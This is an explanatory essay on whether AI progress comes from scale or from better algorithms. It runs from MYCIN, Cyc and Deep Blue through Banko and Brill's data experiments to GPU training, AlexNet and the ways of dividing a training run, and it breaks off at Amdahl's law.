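# Whether AI progress comes from scale or from better algorithms, and whether symbolic methods are returning

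## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people use intelligence for, such as translating a letter, playing Go or proving a theorem. AI systems have improved greatly since the 1950s, and researchers have never agreed on why. Some credit scale, which means larger systems, more training data and more computation, while others credit better algorithms, the procedures that turn data and computation into a working system. The two explanations partly overlap, because some of those procedures matter mainly for letting thousands of processors share one training run.

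A separate dispute is about what kind of system to build. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit discrete structures, such as logical formulas or programs, and processes them using stated rules or search. A neural network stores its knowledge in many adjustable numbers that nobody writes by hand. Neural networks now dominate the field, as symbolic programs did in its early decades. When progress seems to come from something other than size, such as a method that needs less training data, people tend to suggest that symbolic AI is returning.

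### Why a better algorithm need not be a symbolic one

If scale does not explain all the progress, then better algorithms or better data must explain some of it, but better algorithms need not be symbolic. The procedure that trains a neural network is an algorithm, and so is every technique for making it more efficient. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that their method needs 5.17 times less text than the usual recipe to reach the same quality. The method makes two changes to that recipe, neither of them symbolic: it penalises large values inside the network much more strongly, which discourages memorising, and it averages the predictions of several networks.

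The question of scale or algorithms also applies to symbolic AI, which doesn't rely on neural networks. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and searches for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III. Each solver had 200 formulas and 900 seconds per formula. The old solvers on the new computer solved between 71 and 93 formulas, while the new solvers on the old computer solved between 77 and 106. On this benchmark, algorithms therefore contributed at least as much as hardware, though the margin was small.

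Old solvers on the old machine averaged about 53 formulas. New hardware alone adds 27 and new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138. These differences are only a rough guide, because the benchmark has a ceiling of 200 and some formulas are much harder than others. When two causes help each other this much, there may be no single answer to what share of the progress belongs to each. The same difficulty arises with neural networks.

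The step from "less data" to "symbolic" therefore needs a further premise, roughly that explicit knowledge can stand in for examples. *CogSys* (2025), a paper on hardware for systems that mix the two approaches, makes a similar claim, that built-in rules and coded knowledge reduce the dependence on training data. This is plausible, since a program that already has the rules of chess does not have to infer them from games. But symbols are only one of several ways to save data, and we can tell whether a particular improvement came from them only by looking at how the system works.

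### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, runs each sum through a simple curve and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers make up nearly all of the network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's output is random at first too.

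A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average penalty for these predictions on text the model has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The penalty for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the first three words, and the loss is the average of such penalties over all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, one in four gives 1.39 and certainty gives zero. A loss of 3 means the right token typically got a probability of about 5 per cent. Some authors call the same quantity log-perplexity.

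Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The software takes a batch of text and works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process with new batches tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Later stages train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training enables it to use that knowledge.

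### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate that most people use. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find the gradients costs about twice as much again, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens the total is

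C ≈ 6ND.

OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's appendix gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion.

The formula leaves out part of the computation in attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues also give a fuller formula, in which the missing term adds only about 1.4 per cent for GPT-3. The term grows with the length of text the model handles at once, so 6ND is too low for very long texts. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. For other models, N should count only the parameters used for each token.

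The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines D as the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, which is easy to confuse with the size of the dataset. GPT-3's training run, for example, went through its 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of its 410 billion tokens of filtered web text.

Kaplan and colleagues use "scale" to mean parameters (N), data (D) and compute (C). Since C ≈ 6ND, any two of these roughly determine the third. A scaling law is a fitted formula for calculating a model's loss from one or more of them.

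### Putting a better method and more compute in the same unit

Researchers compare a better method with more compute by asking how many times more training compute would give the same improvement in performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model with the better method performs as well as one without it that used five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

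Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f, instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some result, the new method needs C/f(C) to match it. The gain can therefore differ between small and large training runs.

For example, suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10^19, so f(10^20) = 4. Suppose also that the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 10^21, so f(10^22) = 10. The new method is the same in both comparisons. Its advantage grew because the runs grew, so the gain is scale-dependent.

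Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method at 10^20 FLOP to the new method at 10^21, and matches what the old method would have needed 10^22 to achieve. That is a hundredfold gain, measured in the old method's compute. Extra compute accounts for a factor of ten and the new method for the other ten, but at the original size the new method was worth only a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.5 exists only because the laboratory changed both the method and the amount of compute, so an advocate of scale and an advocate of algorithms could each claim it without getting a number wrong. A writer in Gradient Updates, an opinion newsletter that the research group Epoch AI publishes, makes the same point with a graph of capability against compute, in which a constant gain shifts the whole curve sideways and a scale-dependent one changes its slope. In a real case, Gundlach and colleagues found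 that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

A gain applies to a particular measure of performance, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. Some methods also stop improving at a certain point however much compute they get, and beyond that point f is undefined. Nor does a gain have to come from an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Better training text also moves the curve, which is why the same writer in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a bit of a misnomer.

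### Saving compute, saving data and saving time

"More efficient" can mean that a method needs fewer arithmetic operations, needs fewer training examples, or finishes sooner. People often switch between these meanings, and a method can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way of computing attention that runs faster despite doing more arithmetic. A graphics processor has a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. The standard method writes a big table of comparisons to the slow memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention divides the work into blocks that fit in the fast memory, and recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them. The mathematical result is the same. In one test it took 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, or 13 per cent more. But it moved only 4.4 gigabytes through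 the slow memory instead of 40.3, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, almost six times as fast. On a strict count of operations, the compute-equivalent gain for this step would be slightly below 1, a small loss.

Parallelisation, dividing a computation among processors that work at the same time, involves a trade of the same sort. The usual way to spread out training is to use larger batches and give each processor a share of the batch. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient, so training needs fewer steps, but past a certain size the extra examples add very little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that a simple relation describes the trade well:

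(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of training steps needed to reach a given performance, which largely determines the elapsed time. E is the number of examples processed in those steps, which largely determines the compute. Both are compared with the minimum number needed to reach that performance. At what the paper calls the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum of both. Getting within 10 per cent of the minimum number of steps requires eleven times the minimum number of examples.

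Using data more efficiently can take much more compute. Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens. Three of their 300-million-parameter networks, each trained on the data 16 times, together beat the best loss they projected for any single network, however large. Training the three took 48 times the arithmetic of training one such network on the data once. The factor of 5.17 is also a projection, to networks of unlimited size and number. Under the usual recipe, loss on unseen text eventually rises again as the network or the number of passes grows. Since no amount of compute would let that recipe match their result on the same text, the improvement can be expressed as a multiple of data but not of compute.

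### Three tests for "symbolic"

Newell and Simon gave symbolic AI its classic theoretical statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They define symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger structures, called expressions. An expression can designate an object or a process that the system can carry out.

Almost any program manipulates patterns of some sort, so a looser use of the word would cover everything. Three questions do most of the sorting:

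- **Structure.** Is the knowledge held in explicit discrete structures?
- **Operation.** Are the operations on that knowledge stated rules or search?
- **Origin.** Did people write the knowledge, or did the system learn it?

Whether a system is symbolic depends on its structure and how it operates. Where its rules came from is a separate question, because a program could learn them from examples and still be symbolic in every other respect. That question matters because many of the old complaints about symbolic AI are about the labour of writing knowledge down.

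| System | Structure | Operation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based diagnosis program | Yes: "if fever and stiff neck, suspect meningitis" | Yes: it matches rules to facts | People wrote it |
| Language model | No: continuous parameters | No: arithmetic on long lists of numbers | Learned from text |
| AlphaGo, tree search | Yes: positions and legal moves | Yes: search | People wrote the rules of Go |
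| AlphaGo, neural network | No: continuous parameters | No: arithmetic on long lists of numbers | Learned from games |

Multiplying numbers is also a stated rule, but a neural network applies it to millions of parameters that mean nothing individually, whereas the diagnosis program's rule refers to fever. The structure test is still less secure than it looks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a single readable equation, which encodes symbol structures as lists of numbers, can replace the whole process by which certain networks build their internal representations, with almost no change in the networks' behavior. Those networks may be symbolic at some level of description, but their structure is not explicit in the test's sense, because researchers had to find it.

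*Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (2025) describes AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as a symbolic tree search that explores possible continuations of the game and uses a neural network to judge positions. Such combinations of symbolic and neural methods are often called neurosymbolic systems, but *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition. It prefers a strict reading that requires logical reasoning over represented knowledge. This arguably excludes AlphaGo, which searches but does not deduce anything from logical statements. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the symbolic part as a predefined set of symbols and rules, which would include AlphaGo but seems to exclude a system that learns its own rules.

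When a hybrid system improves, it also matters which part got better. If a new version of AlphaGo kept the same tree search and won more games because its network was larger, it would be as symbolic as before.

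## Hand-written rules, statistics and the first case for more data, 1956–2009

### What symbolic AI promised

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* by searching through chains of logical steps. Newell and Simon drew on twenty years of similar programs when they presented the physical symbol system hypothesis in their Turing lecture. It states that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

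"Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show intelligence as broad as a human's. "Necessary" is the bolder claim that anything generally intelligent, including the human brain, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which gives researchers a kind of cause to look for, and they said it could be false. The necessary half would be hard to refute, though, because someone who finds symbol structures inside a neural network can always count the network as a confirmation.

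### One rule of an expert system

The programs people sold and used were much narrower. These expert systems held a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Shortliffe works through one of its rules in *Details of the Consultation System*. Roughly, if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which the medical expert supplied on a scale from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain).

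MYCIN reasoned backwards, so to find an organism's class it tried each rule that could conclude one. This rule needed the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen, which MYCIN got from other rules or from the doctor. In Shortliffe's example, the stain had a certainty of 1.0, the rod shape 0.8 and aerobic growth 0.6. The rule would have failed if any of these had been 0.2 or below. Since all three were higher, MYCIN took the lowest value, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8. It recorded the conclusion with a certainty of 0.48, which other rules supporting the same conclusion could raise.

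All this takes no training data and almost no computation, and a doctor can read the rule and dispute it. But people had to write every rule, and the original system's 200 rules grew to almost 500 by 1978. Some knowledge also fitted the format badly. One expert told the team that if you know where an organism entered the body, it is probably one of the bacteria that usually cause disease from there, unless its stain, shape or oxygen response doesn't match. MYCIN used two special-purpose functions and a stored table of bacteria to express this in a single rule.

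MYCIN described a case using 65 clinical parameters, such as the patient's allergies or the site of a culture. Shortliffe himself called it a dubious assumption that these covered everything clinically relevant. If a case depended on a fact outside those parameters, no rule could mention it, and MYCIN would continue without it.

### Cyc and the price of common sense

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that large programs were limited mainly by the labour they required and by their brittleness on problems their builders did not foresee. The remedy they proposed was more knowledge. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was to give a program the everyday facts that specialists never think to write down, so that it could fall back on common sense or an analogy when its specialist rules didn't cover a problem. Two of Cyc's rules are that you can't be in two places at once and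 that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up.

About five years into the Cyc project, an article titled *Cyc* put the target on the order of 100 million axioms. In a later article, also titled *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million axioms by hand, or about 10,000 per person per year. At that rate, reaching the target would take 10,000 person-years. By the time of a magazine profile, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), Cyc had 15 million rules, and Goldman Sachs was using it to monitor its computer systems. The project had some practical use, but after three decades it was still far from its target.

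Cyc was also a bet on scale. Lenat expected the benefits to come from the sheer number of axioms, which he paid staff to write.

### Deep Blue and the price of search

Other symbolic programs needed scale in the more familiar sense of computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, worked on explicit positions and legal moves, using search and an evaluation function that people designed. It tried a move, then the replies, then the replies to those, scored the positions at the end and assumed that each side would choose its best line. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35. At best, skipping lines that cannot affect the choice reduces that factor to about 6, the square root of 35. Even then, a machine ten times as fast can search little more than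 one move further ahead.

IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's win to brute force and gives its speed as 200 million positions per second. The machine had 480 custom chess chips, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, put each chip's speed at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Together, the chips could have searched about a billion positions per second. The machine averaged only about a fifth of that, probably because this kind of search is hard to parallelise. Which branches are worth searching depends on results from other branches, so chips end up waiting.

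Hsu describes speed as important but secondary in Deep Blue's design, and the chips contained a lot of hand-coded chess knowledge, so "brute force" is a slightly unfair description. But that knowledge alone would not have beaten Kasparov on a machine the size of MYCIN's, and Richard Sutton later used Deep Blue as one of his main examples of computation prevailing over human knowledge. Deep Blue used this computation while playing, not for training.

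### Neural networks and what one layer cannot do

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1958, was an early neural network that learned from examples. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, a simple rule adjusts the weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the perceptron's limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). In the best-known example, a unit should output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The inputs have weights a and b, and the unit outputs 1 when the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0. With only one input on, the output must be 1, so a > t and b > t. Then a + b > 2t ≥ t, and the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights and threshold works for all four cases.

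Adding a layer of units between the input and output solves the problem, but the perceptron's learning rule gives no way to set that layer's weights. Backpropagation makes this possible by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. Others had derived the method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and software still uses it to compute the gradients for training language models.

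### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematic thought

The revival of neural networks also revived them as a theory of the mind, called connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this theory could not be right. They were writing about psychology, but people have applied their argument to AI ever since.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that you don't find English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity and ask what would explain it. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence without the other, because each entry stands alone. If sentences instead have parts, and anything of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase is a sentence, then a person who knows the pattern and the words understands both. They argue that thought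 is systematic in the same way, so thoughts must have parts too, and thinking must respond to how the parts fit together, as it does in a symbol system. A connectionist network, as they describe it, has only units that excite or inhibit one another, and a unit that stands for a whole thought has no parts.

They could have used an older argument, that people can understand indefinitely many sentences and, with finite resources, can do so only by combining parts. But connectionists could deny that people have this ability, since nobody ever does understand infinitely many sentences, whereas systematicity is much harder to deny.

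The obvious solution is to build a symbol system out of network units, much as engineers build one out of transistors. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, because symbols would still describe the thinking, with networks describing only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents the problem as a dilemma: either connectionism cannot explain systematicity, or it does so by implementing a symbol system and is therefore not an alternative to one.

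Paul Smolensky replied that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for something and no single unit does. His construction gives each word a list of numbers and each role in the sentence another list. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the lover role, multiply each of his numbers by each of the role's, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). The girl as beloved gives (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, the whole thought is the sum:

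(3, −1, 2, 1).

We can find who does the loving by taking the numbers in pairs and weighting them by the lover role: 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), represents John. "The girl loves John" combines the same people and roles the other way round, which gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), and the same method recovers both people from it.

So the thought has parts in the sense that they can be recovered exactly, although none of the four numbers stands for John. Fodor and his allies objected that in a symbol system the symbol for John is physically present whenever the larger expression is, and can cause things to happen, whereas in Smolensky's sum it is absent until someone extracts it. Fodor (1997) still rejected the solution nearly a decade later, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. A blog post, *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The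 Harmonic Mind*, reports Smolensky's view that the exchange ended with neither side persuaded.

Smolensky showed that lists of continuous numbers can hold structured thoughts, but he designed the encoding scheme by hand and did not show that a network would find one by itself. Researchers began testing whether modern networks do this decades later.

### Counting words instead of writing rules

Meanwhile, engineers working on speech recognition and translation were giving up hand-written grammars for statistics. A speech recogniser must choose between word sequences that sound alike, and it helps to know which is more common. An n-gram model estimates this by counting short sequences. The probability of "chocolate" after "really like" is the number of times "really like chocolate" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "really like" does. Smoothing formulas assign some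 probability to sequences that never occurred in the text.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, explain why machine learning succeeded first at speech recognition and translation, although these are harder than many other language tasks. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, so programs already have many examples to learn from. People rarely diagram the grammar of sentences in their ordinary work, so experts have to prepare examples for a program to learn that task.

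Early translation programs used elaborate rules relating the grammar and meaning of two languages. By 2009, according to Halevy and colleagues, statistical systems consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases and their translations, with general rules only where they improved the results, as with dates and numbers. These tables were very nearly the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn had contrasted with the way people know a language. They showed how well a system could translate without systematicity if its phrase book was big enough, though this did not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were describing minds.

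It was hardly a victory for neural networks either. A phrase table is explicit and discrete, and anyone can read it. Unlike with hand-written rules, software filled in the table from data.

### Banko and Brill's billion words

The classic experiment comparing more data with better algorithms came from Microsoft, in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001). Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker and had limited time. They could refine the learning algorithm or design better features, but they first tried training existing methods on much more text.

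The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The word was hidden, and the program had to pick one from the context. Nobody had to label the answers by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Researchers had previously trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text.

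They compared four learners:

- **Winnow** multiplies the weights of features up or down after mistakes.
- **The perceptron** adds to them or subtracts from them.
- **Naive Bayes** combines the probabilities of the features as if they were independent.
- **A memory-based learner** looks only at the word before and the word after, and picks whichever candidate it has seen most often between them.

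Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. Researchers who tested on the usual million words would have missed this, because the curve already seems to level off there when plotted on a linear scale.

A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, covers five learners, with decision trees and a rule-learning method in place of naive Bayes. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on one million. But the memory-based learner fell from among the best at one million words to the worst at one billion, while the learner that came last at one million improved a great deal. One of the five could not run on more than 100 million words.

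The results show that both data and algorithms mattered, although people often cite this work as proof that data beats algorithms. Using twenty times as much data improved accuracy by more than the whole gap between the best and worst algorithms at the usual size. Yet the choice of algorithm still mattered at a billion words, and comparing algorithms at a million words would have been a poor guide to which one to choose. In the terms used for compute, one learner's advantage over another was scale-dependent. The effect of voting, which combines several learners' answers, also varied with scale: it helped with very small amounts of text, added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy at the largest sizes.

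Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent, the context contained an informative word that had not appeared in training, so more text might help. In 42 per cent, the nearby words did not show which word was correct, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your" fits almost as well. More text would not fix these errors without a better way of using context.

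The labels in the data also had to be correct. Banko and Brill started with a million labelled words and let ten classifiers label the rest, keeping only unanimous answers. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 per cent to 97.2 with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it was 98.8. For most tasks, correct labels cost money. Banko and Brill estimated that checking part-of-speech labels for a billion words one by one would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour, although they hoped that better tools could cut this to a small fraction.

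### "The unreasonable effectiveness of data"

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, turned this kind of result into general advice. In their experience, a simple model with plenty of data invariably beats a more sophisticated one with less. They recommended unlabelled data because there is so much more of it, and they warned against discarding rare events, which together make up a large share of web data. One of their examples is an algorithm that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

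"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) also argued against hand-coding on grounds of cost. Project Halo had successfully encoded a chemistry textbook in formal logic, at $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would cost ten quadrillion dollars. Formal labels would also leave much of the interpretation still to be done. A table column marked "Company Name" may contain "HP", which could mean Hewlett-Packard or Helmerich & Payne, and you can only tell which from the context.

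Halevy and colleagues still saw a use for logic. They called the choice between hand-coded grammars and n-gram statistics a false dichotomy, because how a system represents knowledge, how it acquires it and how it draws inferences are separate questions. They cited a system that extracted "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" from 100 million pages and combined them logically to find vegetables that help prevent osteoporosis.

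Some readers still took the article as an attack on structure. One blogger, quoted in SmartData Collective's round-up of reactions, complained that it presented the matter as a fight, and pointed out that Google itself depended on the link tag, which is machine-readable structure that people put into web pages. That's a fair point, but it partly supports the article, because millions of people added links for their own purposes without having to be paid $10,000 a page.

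Halevy and colleagues' advice about representations has aged less well. They told researchers to rely on words and word counts, because abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Today's language models consist almost entirely of such representations. In 2009, however, counting had a large practical advantage, which the article mentions in passing. Its running time grows only in proportion to the data, and the work is often easy to divide among many machines. Training a neural network on that much text was far slower.

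## Graphics processors and networks built for parallel training, 2009–2017

In 2009, Halevy and colleagues recommended simple models with plenty of data, but Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) at Stanford drew a different lesson from the same evidence. Their paper, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, cited Banko and Brill's work as a case where simple models won only because people could train them on far more data. If that was the reason, the solution was to make complicated models faster to train.

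### A chip for video games

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores that are good at long, complicated sequences of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of simple ones, because video games have to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and different cores can calculate different entries of the product at the same time. By 2009 single cores had nearly stopped getting faster because they used too much power, and manufacturers were adding more cores instead, so a method that couldn't divide its work among cores would gain little from newer machines.

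Raina and colleagues used a gaming card with 240 cores. Moving data on and off the card was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5 per cent of that time was spent on the multiplication itself. They therefore kept the network's parameters in the card's memory throughout training and sent over examples in large chunks.

On a network layer with about 600,000 connections, the card was 13 times as fast as a two-core CPU. On one with 45 million, it was 73 times as fast and processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. The similar networks that Raina and colleagues found in recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. A two-core CPU was a weak baseline for a card with 240 cores, but an ordinary laboratory could buy either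 machine.

For sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a mixture of a few building blocks, they also changed the algorithm. The established ways of finding the right mixture were hard to divide among cores. In the new version, each core works out the best amount of one block, treating the other amounts as fixed. The program then moves all the amounts together in the resulting direction until the description stops improving. The new version ran 5 to 15 times as fast as the older method on a CPU.

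### AlexNet

Three years later, a result from the University of Toronto persuaded most of the field. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest asked programs to sort images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. The winning entry in the 2012 contest averaged the predictions of several such networks. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of about 18 per cent on the same measure.

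Much of AlexNet was old. Its convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image, go back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such layers with backpropagation by 1989. Other groups had already trained convolutional networks on GPUs. One newer part was a simpler function inside each unit, which outputs zero if the sum of its weighted inputs is negative and the sum itself otherwise. In a small test, a network using this function reached 25 per cent training error six times as fast as one using the usual S-shaped function. Another newer part was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that same year. It switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that they can't rely too heavily on one another. The dataset, ImageNet, was also new, dating from 2009.

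The network was split across two cards because it didn't fit into one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Each card held half the filters, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. The two-card network's error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. So a large dataset and a larger network contributed to the win, but a network of that size would have overfitted badly without dropout, and training would have been much slower with the older activation function.

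### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve graphics cards

Google tried a more expensive way to reach scale. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each image. One of its units learned to tell faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another unit responded to cats, which made the network famous.

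Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment on three machines with four GPUs each. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days, and its best face unit reached 88.2 per cent on a similar test. They achieved this speed partly by altering the network. Their first code ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks, so that all the units in a block receive the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion.

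Coates and colleagues then trained a network of 11 billion parameters on 16 machines in about three days. It did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion-parameter network: its best face unit scored 86.5 per cent, and the score of the best cat unit fell from 73.0 to 69.4. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new ways of analysing them. The test is narrow, because a larger network could represent faces across many units and so score worse on its best single unit. Even so, making a network six times as large had become fairly easy, and nobody yet knew how to benefit from the extra size. AlexNet had far more influence, with a thirtieth as many parameters as the 1.8-billion-parameter network.

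### Three ways to divide a training run

These systems divided their work differently, and the choice determines how much the processors have to communicate.

In data parallelism, every processor holds a complete copy of the network and calculates a gradient from its share of the batch. The processors then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The drawback is that they must exchange gradients, each with as many numbers as the network has parameters. Coates and colleagues considered a network with 250 million parameters, whose gradient takes up one gigabyte. A GPU needed only milliseconds per image to calculate the gradient, but sending it over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds. InfiniBand, the faster connection they bought, could in principle send it in about a seventh of a second.

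Google's system reduced the waiting by letting its copies of the network differ. It ran five copies, each spread over 169 machines. Each copy fetched the current parameters from central servers, calculated a gradient and sent it back without waiting for the others, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. However, some gradients were slightly out of date because another copy had changed the parameters in the meantime.

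Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer. Suppose a layer turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others, using a million weights. Four processors can each hold 250,000 of the weights and calculate 250 of the outputs. But the next layer may need all 1,000 outputs, so the processors have to exchange results at nearly every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This works well only over very fast connections, such as those inside one machine. AlexNet divided its layers between two GPUs in a similar way, and Coates and colleagues gave each GPU a region of the image.

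Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a block of consecutive layers. With four processors, the first might have layers 1 to 10, the second 11 to 20, and so on. If the whole batch went through in one piece, three processors would always be idle, so the software cuts the batch into smaller pieces. The first processor starts on the next piece as soon as it has passed one on. With eight pieces, the batch takes 11 turns and each processor works for 8 of them, so it is idle 27 per cent of the time. With 32 pieces, that falls to 9 per cent. Processors send each other only the results at the boundaries between blocks, so the method suits slower connections. Large training runs now generally combine all three forms of parallelism.

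### Why a thousand processors may do the work of twenty

Whatever the method, some of the work usually has to happen in order. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much this matters. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on n processors and the rest cannot, then the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

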